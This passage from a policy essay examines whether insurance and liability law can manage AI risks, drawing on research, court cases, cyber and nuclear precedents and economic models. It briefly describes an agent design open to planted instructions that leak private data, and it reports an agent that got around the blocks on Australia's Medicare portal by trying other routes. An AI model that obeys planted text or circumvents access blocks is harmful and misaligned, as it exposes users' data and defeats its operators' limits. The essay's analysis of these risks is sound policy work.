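The real market is somewhere in between. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. If the 1,000 firms are split evenly among three models, and each model has its own 1% chance of failing each year, a single failure still costs about $333 million, and the insurer faces one in about 3 years out of 100.

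Firms that use the same model don't necessarily have losses at the same time, though. The agent in case B misread dates because of how one firm's old database wrote them. But a newly discovered way to plant instructions could affect every customer in the same week. Nobody has good data on how much of the risk is specific to one firm and how much is shared.

### Berliner's nine criteria

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, published in 1982. The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's think tank, applied them to generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

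| Criterion | What an insurer wants | The difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance | Without systematic testing, nobody can tell whether failures are random |
| Maximum possible loss (fails) | A worst case it can afford | Faulty code could disrupt many companies at once |
| Average loss (fails) | Moderate claims | Misinformation and regulatory penalties can be very expensive |
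| Frequency | Enough similar losses to estimate a rate | There is little data, and uses differ widely |
| Information (fails) | Customers who cannot hide their conduct | Insurers struggle to check how customers manage AI |
| Premiums | A price that covers costs and that customers can afford | Uncertainty raises the price, especially for small firms |
| Limits | Cover large enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
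| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Some output is harmful or biased |
| Law | Clear rules on what is legal and who is liable | Copyright, liability and AI rules are still changing |

CSIS counts three criteria that generative AI failed, five that it had difficulty meeting and one that it met with little trouble. The Geneva Association calls its own ratings subjective and thinks older AI systems built for one narrow task do much better.

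CSIS's verdict on average loss seems too harsh. Its supporting list includes the C$812 that Air Canada paid after its chatbot gave a customer a wrong answer, a $25 million deepfake fraud against the engineering firm Arup, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement over copied books. An insurer would not have to average these losses, because it can sell separate policies for each kind. The insurance law scholars Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue along these lines in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that courts and insurers should analyse AI liability in separate categories, and that liability for bodily injury need not raise the same problems as other kinds.

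The lack of information is more serious. Suppose half the firms have a 1% chance of losing $1 million and half have a 5% chance, and the insurer cannot tell them apart. It has to charge everyone about $30,000. The careful firms expect to lose only $10,000, so many of them drop out, and the price rises towards $50,000. Economists call this adverse selection, and there are already signs of it. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 companies, the firms keenest to buy AI cover were heavy users and those that had already had a serious incident (reported in the trade publication Carrier Management, 2025).

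Insurers may not know which customers use AI. CSIS cites a 2025 survey of the Lloyd's insurance market in London, whose organisers found insurers "remote" from their customers' use of AI. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one business in five claimed to have a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

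More claims will help insurers estimate how often losses occur, but Trout and colleagues point out that the length of task an agent can finish alone doubles roughly every four months. By the time an insurer has three years of claims, the agents that caused them will be long out of date. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers test each customer's system and use the scores to set the price.

### Silent cover and the new exclusions

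Most business insurance policies today neither include nor exclude AI. Insurers call this silent cover, and according to Trout and colleagues it accounted for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026. It protects customers to some extent, and Abraham and Sharkey give it as one reason not to worry about insurability. But it is poor evidence for premise 7, because insurers did not charge for the risk. CSIS quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, which said in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model or price AI risks.

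Insurers have begun to close the gap by excluding AI. A general liability policy covers a business that accidentally injures someone or damages property, and it also covers "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. In January 2026, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk that writes standard forms for American insurers introduced three optional exclusions. The National Law Review describes what each removes when the harm arises from generative AI:

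- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the part of the policy that covers a company's products and completed work.

More than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80% of the requests, according to CSIS. Insurers with approval do not have to use the exclusions, so these figures do not show how many businesses have lost cover. AIG, for example, automatically adopts standard forms but has said it has no plans to use the AI exclusion. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that if they impose AI exclusions, it will advise clients to go elsewhere, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Verisk is considering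 further exclusions for AI agents.

The insurer W.R. Berkley has proposed much broader wording that would exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including any product that incorporates it. If a customer slipped on a wet floor in a shop and her lawyer alleged that AI software had drawn up the cleaning schedule, the insurer could refuse to defend the shop, even if the allegation turned out to be false.

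CSIS also relies on a chart, adapted from the broker Aon, that sets 14 kinds of AI loss against eight kinds of policy. The chart marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. This exaggerates the gap, because a business needs only one policy to cover each loss, and nobody expects an employment policy to cover patent infringement. The chart still helps to show what the new forms could do, because the few combinations it marks as covered include bodily injury and property damage under general and product liability policies, coverage that CG 40 47 and CG 35 08 remove.

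### Unclear wording, deliberate acts and fines

American courts generally read unclear wording in a policy against the insurer, because the insurer wrote it, and they make the insurer prove that an exclusion applies. Both rules matter a great deal for silent cover. In 2017, the NotPetya cyberattack, which the American government blamed on Russia, disabled thousands of computers at the drug company Merck. Its insurers refused to pay about $1.4 billion, arguing that their policies excluded acts of war. In 2023, a New Jersey appeal court read the exclusion narrowly and found that it did not apply to a cyberattack on a company that had nothing to do with a war. The parties settled in January 2024.

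The rule helps a customer only after the customer has shown that the loss falls within the cover. An insurer may argue that what an AI system did was not an accident. In February 2026, according to CSIS, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers did not have to defend it against thousands of claims that its social media are addictive, although the claimants alleged negligent design. In case C, the provider's cover might depend on how its cyber policy defines "user". If a user has to be an employee or a contractor, the policy may not cover the loss when an agent emails the table to a stranger.

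The rule also does little against Berkley's wording, which is extremely broad but fairly clear. A customer could still argue about what counts as AI. No court has ruled on the new exclusions, so nobody knows how broadly judges will apply them.

Exclusions for deliberate harm are much older. Policies almost always exclude it because policyholders could otherwise profit from causing it. California forbids insurers to pay for a loss that the policyholder caused wilfully. In case D, the firm could not insure itself against claims from the customers it defrauded. The provider's policy might cover the victims' claims if they accused the provider of carelessness. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts companies that lie about what their AI can do in the same long-established category.

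When an agent acts, it can be hard for an insurer to say whether the act was deliberate, because the insurer has to decide whose intention counts. The agent that got around the blocks on Australia's Medicare portal did so on purpose, in the sense that it tried other routes after the first one failed, but OpenAI had not told it to.

Many liability policies also exclude fines, and some places forbid insuring them because insurance would weaken the punishment. A few AI policies partly cover them. For example, AXA XL sells an addition to its cyber policy that covers violations of the EU's AI Act, unless the customer acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

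### Policies written for AI

A small specialist market insures AI risk. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018. It agrees on an error rate with the customer and pays up to $50 million if the model does worse, without anyone having to sue. Armilla, backed by Lloyd's, pays up to $25 million for losses from false answers, poor performance and breaches of regulation. Testudo, which launched its policy in January 2026, covers lawsuits against companies that use generative AI. AIUC offers up to $50 million, but only to customers that meet its own safety standard and undergo outside testing every quarter.

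These limits would be more than enough for most providers. The payment provider from the discussion of bonds could insure its $10 million risk for a fair premium of $200,000 a year, or $50,000 with the safeguards. Either premium would be far easier to fund than a $6.7 million bond.

AXA XL's addition protects companies that develop or run their own models but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT, as most small businesses do. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by a failure at the company supplying the model. In the example of the 1,000 firms, this would remove the billion-dollar year and bring the premium back down, but it would leave every firm uninsured when the shared model failed. To apply the exclusion, an insurer would need logs that show whether the fault lay in the model or in the firm's own software.

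Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 policies and exclusions. They relied on insurers' public statements, which may be more generous than the contracts. They place one common design outside conventional insurance: an agent that can read private data, takes in text from strangers and can send messages out. Anyone who can get an instruction to such an agent can steal the data. The agent in case C has this design. They think such agents need better controls before anyone insures them. That is sensible, because a gateway that blocked emails to unlisted addresses would remove most of the danger for very little money.

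Abraham and Sharkey expect the market to fill the remaining gaps. Cyber insurance also began with a few tiny policies and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Abraham and Sharkey may well be right about ordinary injuries, errors and leaks. Cyber insurance has survived events that hit many companies at once, including NotPetya, and some people in the industry see the warnings about AI as part of a campaign to sell new policies, as PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports. But CSIS estimates that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and businesses are adopting AI agents much faster.

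### The largest developers

The insurance available to companies that make AI models is small compared with their possible losses. CSIS cites an October 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic's copyright settlement alone was five times that amount. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying part of the settlement with its own money, though how much is unclear.

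Insurers that specialise in AI told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers' potential liabilities run to tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Those estimates may be too high, since these insurers want to sell cover and many of the claims against developers may fail, but even $10 billion would be more than 30 times OpenAI's reported coverage limit. Testudo's chief executive said the developers would happily buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

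The largest developers can pay many claims themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company. A captive sets aside money for claims, but that money is the developer's own unless an outside reinsurer takes on part of the risk.

### Selling the risk to investors

Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Insurers already use them for hurricanes and earthquakes. In the version that AI Frontiers proposes, a developer sets up a separate company, which sells bonds and keeps the proceeds in safe assets. The developer pays the investors every year. If a defined AI disaster happens, some or all of the investors' money pays for the damage.

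The yearly payment, as a share of the money invested, is

*L + m × L,*

where L is the expected yearly loss and m is the extra that investors demand for taking the risk. AI Frontiers assumes that L is 2% and m is between 4 and 6, so the developer pays 10–14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they would raise roughly $350–500 million.

The advantage is that the money is set aside before a disaster, so victims would not depend on whether the developer could still pay. But $500 million shared among five developers is only a third of Anthropic's settlement. AI Frontiers estimates that the market could reach $3–5 billion within years, but acknowledges that the chance of a catastrophe is highly uncertain, so the 2% is little more than a guess.

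Investors have a particular reason to be wary of backing insurance against AI disasters. Hurricanes have little effect on the stock market, but an AI disaster would probably send AI shares down sharply, so investors would lose on both the insurance and their shares. They could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but would presumably want a higher payment to cover the cost.

It is also unclear why developers would buy the bonds. They would pay five to seven times the expected loss to cover a catastrophe that might leave them unable to pay damages anyway. AI Frontiers suggests that regulators could require the bonds as a condition of a licence. That may be the only way to create a large market, but the private market would then depend on regulation.

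### Governments as the last insurer

Trout and colleagues think private insurers could just about handle catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. They expect governments to provide most of the cover beyond that.

Governments have helped insure risks that private insurers refused to cover alone. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private insurers would not cover nuclear power stations on their own. Each operator now buys private insurance, all the operators contribute if an accident costs more than that, and the federal government acts as a backstop. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, which held up construction projects and grounded airlines until the government stepped in. Congress created a federal terrorism insurance programme the following year. CSIS prefers the nuclear model for AI, partly because Trout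 and colleagues warn that the terrorism programme works as a subsidy and may have made its customers less careful.

In the AI version that Trout and colleagues sketch, about $500 million of private cover pays first, followed by an industry fund in the low tens of billions. If the fund is $20 billion and a disaster costs $60 billion, insurers pay $500 million, developers pay $20 billion and taxpayers pay the remaining $39.5 billion. The industry fund is harder to arrange for AI than for nuclear power, where about a hundred American reactors share the bill. If only five developers shared it, each would owe $4 billion, probably while its own shares were collapsing, and four of the five would be paying for a competitor's mistake.

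Lawmakers would also have to define the event that opens the fund. Reactor sites are known and an accident at one is easy to identify, but a faulty model might cause small losses at thousands of companies, in software that each company had modified. CSIS wants the law to specify in advance what kind of model failure counts, how large the total loss must be and which official decides, to avoid another dispute like Merck's.

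The government would need to charge for its layer of coverage too, because otherwise a $200 billion disaster would cost the developers no more than a $21 billion one.

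## Whether insurance makes AI developers more careful

An insurer that covers a company's accidents wants the company to have fewer of them, but the coverage gives the company less reason to worry about them. According to the second half of premise 7, insurers will police the risks they accept. Insurance makes people safer only if this policing prevents more harm than the coverage causes.

### What an insurer can do

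Suppose the provider of the database agent asks for a $1 million liability policy. The insurer has several ways to influence how the provider runs its business:

- Before selling the policy, it can ask what the agent has access to, or hire testers to attack it, and turn away a provider that does badly.
- It can make safeguards a condition of cover, such as a gateway that blocks emails to unlisted addresses.
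- It can charge a careful provider a lower premium.
- It can inspect the system during the year, in case the provider drops the gateway once it has the policy.
- It can leave the provider to pay the first part of every loss, known as the deductible.
- It can refuse to pay if the provider lied or broke a condition.

In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked an American court to cancel a cyber policy it had sold to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The manufacturer had stated that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires users to provide something besides a password. After a ransomware attack, Travelers said that the authentication protected only the firewall, and the manufacturer agreed to cancel the policy.

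The threat of losing cover gives customers a reason to be honest, but Travelers learned about the problem only after the attack. Refusing claims can also hurt victims. If the database provider lost its cover for lying, the people whose details leaked might get nothing. Many countries avoid this in compulsory car insurance by making the insurer pay the victim and then reclaim the money from the driver.

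### When cover makes a company careless

The payment provider from the discussion of bonds faces a 2% yearly chance of a $10 million loss and can cut that chance to 0.5% by spending $100,000 on safeguards. Whether it does so depends on how much it can pay and how the insurer sets the premium.

| Provider's position | What the safeguards save it each year | Does it buy them? |
|---|---|---|
| Can pay $10 million, no insurance | $150,000 | Yes |
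| Has only $1 million, no insurance | $15,000 | No |
| Full insurance, same premium for everyone | Nothing | No |
| Full insurance, premium equal to its own expected loss | $150,000 | Yes |

Insurance with a flat premium makes the rich provider careless. The poor provider becomes careful if its premium accurately reflects its risk, but it would buy that policy only if required to. Without insurance or safeguards, it expects to lose $20,000 a year, whereas the safeguards and an accurate premium would cost it $150,000.

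A deductible helps a little. Let c be the cost of the safeguards, d the amount by which they lower the chance of a loss, k the deductible and g the discount on the premium. The insured provider buys the safeguards if

*g + d × k > c.*

With a $1 million deductible, d × k is $15,000, so the discount still has to exceed $85,000. The insurer could instead make the safeguards a condition of cover, but then it would have to check that they are in place and working.

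Insurance can also make AI developers less careful after something has gone wrong. According to *LawAI Research Notes I*, an insured developer may be slower to fix or withdraw a faulty model because the insurer shares the cost of the delay.

### The argument among insurance scholars

Ben-Shahar and Logue argued in 2012 that insurers could take over some of the government's work on safety, and they had real examples. Trout recounts that American car insurers developed crash tests long before the government's road safety agency did, and that property insurers rated local building codes and lobbied for stricter ones. Car insurers also lobbied to make airbags compulsory.

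Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz were more doubtful in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). One of their reasons is that an insurer that improves safety can lose customers to competitors. Suppose an insurer spends $2 million finding out which safeguards prevent leaks, and its customers adopt them. A rival that spent nothing on the research can then offer those customers cheaper cover.

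A liability insurer can also reduce what its customers owe without reducing the harm they do. Shauhin Talesh's study of insurance against discrimination claims, which Trout cites, found that insurers mostly coached employers on avoiding lawsuits and did much less to promote fair treatment.

Still, insurance sometimes reduces harm, and even Abraham and Schwarcz accept that insurers specialising in one industry can be good at this. The useful question is under what conditions it does.

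### Trout's conditions

Trout's 2025 article answers it in general before turning to AI. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Imagine firms that understand the risks, can pay for any harm they do, and face courts that work properly. They take the right amount of care without insurance.
2. Real firms often take too little care, because something distorts their incentives.
3. Insurance adds moral hazard, which lowers their care further.
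4. Insurers use their tools to raise it again.
5. Insurance reduces harm on balance if step 4 more than makes up for step 3.

If firms are ideal, as in step 1, an insurer can at best undo the harm its own policy causes, so insurance can reduce harm only where some other problem already existed.

Trout concludes that insurers have the most room to help with rare accidents that cost over $100 million and mainly hurt outsiders. A firm that injures its own customers loses business, so it has some reason to be careful even without liability, but it has less reason when the victims are strangers. Firms also learn from frequent small accidents but not from disasters that have yet to happen. Trout writes that insurers "will never replace the police", and the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, as in case D, because the wrongdoer cannot insure against it.

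Insurers try hardest to prevent accidents when a few large policies carry most of the risk. People in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. Specialist insurers do better at prevention than general insurers. Mutuals, which are owned by their customers, also do better because those customers keep the savings from fewer accidents.

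The effect of insurance also depends on the liability rule. In negligence cases, courts often compare a company's conduct with normal practice in its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry could then save money by keeping normal practice undemanding, since every new safeguard might become a standard that its other customers fail to meet. Under strict liability, the insurer has to pay even if its customer followed normal practice, so it is better off preventing accidents.

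### Fuel tanks, cars and company directors

The best evidence that insurers can reduce losses comes from American petrol stations, whose underground tanks sometimes leak into drinking water. Many states ran funds that paid for the clean-up and charged owners the same whatever the condition of their tanks. When Michigan's fund ended in the 1990s, owners had to buy private insurance, with premiums that depended on factors such as the tank's age. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White used 14 years of records from individual sites to estimate that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20%, or over 3,000 leaks in eight years, because owners replaced or closed their worst tanks.

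This compares insurance that prices risk with insurance that does not, so it does not show that insured owners are more careful than uninsured ones. The insurers could also easily find out a tank's age, and they had thousands of similar tanks from which to learn how age affects leaks. An AI insurer can find out which model an agent runs on and what it has access to, but much less is known about how these affect losses, and the provider can change them overnight.

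Trout also cites a study by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman of American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. The drivers who volunteered were already safer than average, and monitoring made them 30% safer still. An AI provider could similarly share its agent's logs with its insurer, if its customers agreed. Insurers know that behavior such as hard braking predicts crashes, but they would have to discover the equivalent warning signs for agents, and everyday logs may contain few signs of a rare disaster.

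Insurance for company directors, which pays when shareholders or others sue a company's managers, is a less encouraging case. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith found that these insurers often fail to take steps that could meaningfully limit misconduct. A likely reason is that managers choose the policy and shareholders pay for it, so an intrusive insurer would lose customers. The same could happen in AI, because the executives who decide how fast to release a model would also choose the insurer.

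### Cyber insurance

The closest precedent is cyber insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurance will make AI safe, think it failed for several connected reasons:

- For a long time, companies rarely had to report attacks unless personal data leaked, so insurers had little data on how often attacks happened and what they cost.
- Insurers assessed customers with long questionnaires, which often missed how a company had set up its safeguards. (International Control Services could truthfully have said that it had multi-factor authentication *somewhere*.)
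- Most premiums depended on a company's revenue or industry, so a company that spent more on security seldom paid less.
- Insurers had little good evidence about which safeguards worked best, partly because the lawyers they hired sometimes kept such details out of the record.
- Brokers and customers wanted quick assessments, and a stricter insurer risked losing business.

In terms of the payment provider, this is close to the third row of the table.

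Trout is more impressed with the insurers. In 2017, the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet the cyber insurance industry paid out only 32.4% of its premiums in claims that year, less than in the years before. But much of that cost, including Merck's $1.4 billion claim, fell under ordinary property policies, which the percentage leaves out. The share of premiums paid out rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, and insurers doubled or tripled the premiums of many customers. Schwarcz and Wolff attribute the rise to a surge in ransomware that insurers had not expected. Trout attributes it to the pandemic and notes that the figures later returned to normal.

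These numbers mainly measure whether insurers made money. An insurer that collects three dollars for every dollar it pays out will do well even if none of its customers become more careful. Trout recognises that getting the total right is weak evidence that insurers priced individual customers correctly.

The best evidence of a safety benefit is that insurers pushed customers to adopt basic protections. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' nervousness about cyber risk with making multi-factor authentication standard, and Schwarcz and Wolff agree that many insurers require it. This seems like an achievement, though security experts were recommending multi-factor authentication anyway, and it is hard to say how much sooner companies adopted it because of insurers.

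AI shares most of the conditions that caused trouble for cyber insurance. Companies do not have to report most AI incidents, attackers adapt, and there is little agreement on which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for self-driving cars, because crashes are visible and frequent enough for insurers to learn from. AI insurers do have one advantage over cyber insurers. They can run thousands of attacks on a copy of an agent before selling a policy, which would be much harder to do to a whole company.

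Schwarcz and Wolff mainly regret how long regulators took to require companies to report cyberattacks. They think regulators could have done so twenty years earlier if they had not assumed that insurers would collect the data.

### Nuclear power

American Nuclear Insurers, which covers nuclear operators' liability to outsiders under the Price-Anderson Act, does most of what advocates of insurance want. Its nuclear engineers inspect the plants, and the results affect the premiums. It was already insuring operators in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Trout thinks sceptics of insurance have a point here, although nobody can know how many accidents there would have been without the insurer.

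After the accident, the operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants and relies heavily on peer pressure. They also set up a mutual insurer, which accepts only members of the institute and uses its inspections in setting premiums. Trout considers this an unusually effective case of an industry regulating itself.

It is very hard to isolate what insurance contributed, however, because the insurer had a lot of help. A federal regulator could take away an operator's licence, and the institute once used this power by passing damaging information about a plant's owner to the regulator. Two senior executives lost their jobs as a result. Federal rules also became stricter after 1979.

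The timing is also discouraging. From 1975 the law made all operators share the cost of a major accident at any plant, but they would pay only after it happened. Trout points out that they created the mutual only after Three Mile Island.

Nuclear operators depended on one another's reputations, but this did not always make them more open. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing evidence about both companies began to come out. Other operators pressed the two companies to settle, and they did.

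AI resembles nuclear power in that it has few leading developers and a disaster at one would hurt them all. But American electricity companies mostly had regional monopolies, so sharing safety methods did them little competitive harm. AI developers compete for the same customers and would be reluctant to show their systems to an institute run by their rivals. They also need no federal licence to operate, so an AI version of the institute would have no comparable threat to rely on.

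### What insurance might fix at the largest developers

Trout expected inability to pay damages to be the main distortion among frontier AI developers, but concluded that it was not. Trout put the most that private insurers could cover for one company at $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay that themselves. It was less clear that start-ups could, and Trout counted OpenAI, then valued at $300 billion, among the uncertain cases. A company can't pay claims directly from its valuation, which an accident could quickly reduce.

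The race for market share seems a bigger problem. Customers notice when a model makes things up, so developers have commercial reasons to fix that, but protection against a rare catastrophe wins few customers. In one survey, 70% of machine learning researchers said that safety research deserved more priority. This is some evidence that it is neglected, though the survey only measured researchers' opinions.

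Trout points out that accurate premiums would not slow the race, because each developer would face the same choice as before and just pay for accidents in advance. To slow it, insurers would have to impose requirements or invest in safety themselves. An insurer is well placed to do this because it has no stake in which of its customers wins.

Overconfidence adds to the danger, because if several developers are equally able to release a risky model, the one that most underestimates the risk is likely to release one first. Insurers have more practice at thinking about rare losses, and European rules require them to hold enough money to survive all but the worst year in 200. But Trout's own case studies include terrorism before September 2001 and business closures during the pandemic, two risks that insurers badly missed because they had hardly considered them. They could easily miss the risk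 of an AI catastrophe for the same reason.

Finally, developers may invest too little in safety research because rivals can copy the results. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI explains that liability does not solve this, because it makes developers pay for the harm they cause but does not reward them for helping others avoid causing harm. An insurer that covered every major developer would benefit whenever the research prevented an accident at any of them.

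Trout does not expect the market to supply such an insurer, and recommends a law requiring insurance. The details matter a great deal:

| | Law that Trout thinks would do little | Law that Trout recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and businesses that use AI | The few developers of the most advanced models |
| Harms covered | A wide range, including small accidents | Named catastrophes, such as failures of critical infrastructure |
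| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | None for the named catastrophes |
| Insuring through one's own subsidiary | Allowed | Forbidden |

The last row matters because a developer's own subsidiary would do little to police its parent. Trout's conversations with insurers suggested that a few hundred million dollars of cover would cost 6–10% of the limit each year, and that the market would probably fail above about $500 million. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. Trout proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make existing insurers cover them jointly if they don't.

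Schwarcz and Wolff object that insurers will not be able to tell careful developers from careless ones. Trout replies that insurers can still require specific safeguards, and that even a crude premium based on a company's size makes it more expensive to deploy AI widely. The second point is correct but limited, because a provider that pays 1% of its revenue however careful it is has slightly less reason to expand but no extra reason to be careful.

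I find Trout's case for this kind of insurance fairly persuasive, but it is a case for a public programme. The government would choose the risks, create the demand, ban the subsidiaries and let competitors cooperate. The programme would also need liability law. The Institute for Law & AI makes this point in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), against the idea that insurance alone would make developers bear the costs they impose.

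### A nuclear-style liability rule for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes combining compulsory insurance with strict, limited and exclusive liability for a narrow set of catastrophes. The developer would have to compensate outsiders however careful it had been, up to a cap, and nobody else would be liable.

Strict and exclusive liability helps victims, who know whom to sue and need not prove carelessness. It also helps insurers, which can put all their money behind one policy for each developer instead of many policies for its suppliers and customers. With a cap on liability, insurers also know the most they could have to pay. If the cap were $2 billion and a disaster cost $5 billion, the victims or the government would have to bear the other $3 billion. In a later article, Trout accepts that a cap weakens incentives but suggests that the effect is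 small if the cap is high, because a company facing a $2 billion loss will probably already be doing most of what it can to prevent a disaster.

The Price-Anderson Act caps liability at the most insurance the nuclear industry can get, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025). For AI, a cap set this way would depend on how much coverage insurers are willing to sell, not on how much harm a model could cause.

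Exclusive liability is harder to justify for AI than for nuclear power. The nuclear operator, which bears the liability, runs the plant every day, while an AI developer is often more like the company that designed the reactor. If a customer gave an AI agent the password to a power grid and the agent shut the grid down, the customer would not be liable, even though it could easily have prevented the disaster. Trout presents the scheme as an aid to regulation, not a replacement for it.

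### Certificates tied to insurance

Most insurers do little to set AI safety standards, and CSIS describes them as "regulating by withdrawal". The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company is an exception. Its standard for customers, AIUC-1, covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Outside testers return every quarter, so a customer cannot pass once and then drop its safeguards.

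Trout and the company's founders, Dattani and Kvist, argue for this approach in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. They compare it to fire insurance in Benjamin Franklin's Philadelphia, which rewarded people for building safely.

An insurer that certifies a dangerous agent has to pay for the damage, whereas an auditor mostly risks its reputation. This is a good reason to trust an insurer's certificate more, provided the company issuing it bears a substantial share of the losses. If it earns fees from certificates while other insurers pay the claims, it is tempted to be lenient, much like the auditors Weil criticises.

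These policies mostly protect businesses against small and medium losses from agents they sell or use. Those businesses already want agents that work, so by Trout's own reasoning, insurers can help least with these accidents.

Nobody seems to have published data showing that certified agents cause fewer incidents, and in December 2025 Trout thought it was too early to tell how such policies affect care. Comparing certified companies with uncertified ones would not settle it, because careful companies are probably more likely to seek a certificate, just as safer drivers volunteered for monitoring. The insurer could instead certify a randomly chosen half of its applicants first and compare them with the rest. But if 2% of agents caused a serious incident each year and certification halved that, the insurer would need about 2,300 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the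 difference within a year. Measuring how often the same attacks succeed before and after certification would be quicker, but it would only cover attacks the testers had thought of.

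## What rules set in advance do that payments after harm cannot

Insurers and auditors can make a developer more careful before anyone gets hurt, but only if the developer has bought a policy or an audit. A legislature can require the same precautions of a developer that wants neither. Premise 8 is that this power is unnecessary because having to pay after harm has the same effect, even when the harm is too large for anyone to pay for or money cannot repair it.

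### Four considerations

Shavell, whose theory of judgment-proof parties explains why small bonds deter too little, compared the two approaches in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983). He argued that the better choice depends on:

- whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk
- whether the company could pay for the harm
- whether the company might escape a lawsuit
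- what each system costs to run.

An ordinary mistake, such as the misread dates in case B, is different from a catastrophe in which a model gives a terrorist group the missing steps for making a deadly virus.

The firm and its provider know far more about the old database than a regulator could, and any general rule about merging customer records would be wrong for many databases. Knowledge about the virus is more scattered. The developer knows its model best, but government laboratories and intelligence agencies know more about which steps are hard and who is trying to learn them, and they cannot publish this. A regulator collecting incident reports from every developer might also notice a pattern that no single developer could see. But the developer probably knows more about which safeguards would work on its model, so these differences in knowledge don't clearly favour regulation, even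 for the virus.

The provider can refund a $2,000 fee, and with insurance it can pay for most ordinary mistakes. But a pandemic could cost trillions of dollars, which is more than any company or insurer has.

The firm knows who migrated its database, so the provider cannot easily avoid a claim. After an attack with the virus, investigators might never learn whether the terrorists used a model, or which one. Some ordinary errors also never reach court. If an agent overcharged a million shoppers by 50 cents each, it would take $500,000, but no shopper would sue over 50 cents. Class actions can help, but a company's terms may rule them out, so a consumer protection agency should handle such cases.

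Liability is cheap to run when harm is rare, because courts act only after harm occurs. Shavell argues in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that courts should therefore tend to examine a company's conduct in more detail than regulators do. Suppose agents do a million database jobs a year and 1% go wrong. Inspecting every job for $100 would cost $100 million. If a tenth of the 10,000 failures led to a hearing at $1,500 each, the hearings would cost $1.5 million.

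Inspecting the developers of the most advanced models is practical because there are only a few of them, and it has to happen before the harm to prevent it. But inspection may not be worth its cost. If a $20 million yearly inspection cut the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by a tenth, it would pay for itself only if the chance without inspection was above 1 in 5,000 a year, and nobody knows whether it is.

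Premise 8 therefore holds fairly well for ordinary mistakes by a provider the customer can identify. It fails for the virus, because a developer that could not pay and might never face a lawsuit has far too little reason to prevent the harm.

### Using both

Most AI risks lie somewhere between these two. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) covers the whole range. Each company knows how much harm, h, it would do in an accident, but the regulator knows only how h varies across companies. Under liability alone, a company chooses its care, x, as in Shavell's judgment-proof model, but the formula now includes q, the chance of a lawsuit:

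*x + p(x) × q × min(h, y).*

A company takes too little care if it might escape a lawsuit or if its assets are worth less than the harm it could cause. A regulator that must set one standard for everyone picks the level of care that is right for the average company, so the safest companies spend too much on care and the most dangerous spend too little.

In Shavell's numerical example, the harm from an accident, h, is spread evenly from $10,000 to $100,000. The chance of an accident when x dollars are spent on care, p(x), is e^(−0.1x), so each extra dollar lowers that chance by about a tenth. A regulator acting alone would do best to require $86.12 of care.

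| Company's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better tool if used alone | Best standard if companies are also liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

When companies have $80,000 and will probably face a lawsuit, the regulator can set a lower standard because most of them will exceed it for fear of damages. Only companies that would do less than about $13,000 of harm spend more because of the rule. When companies have $60,000 and an even chance of escaping a lawsuit, none of them does more than the standard requires, so liability adds no further precaution. The developer of the model that helped make the virus has a weaker incentive than these companies.

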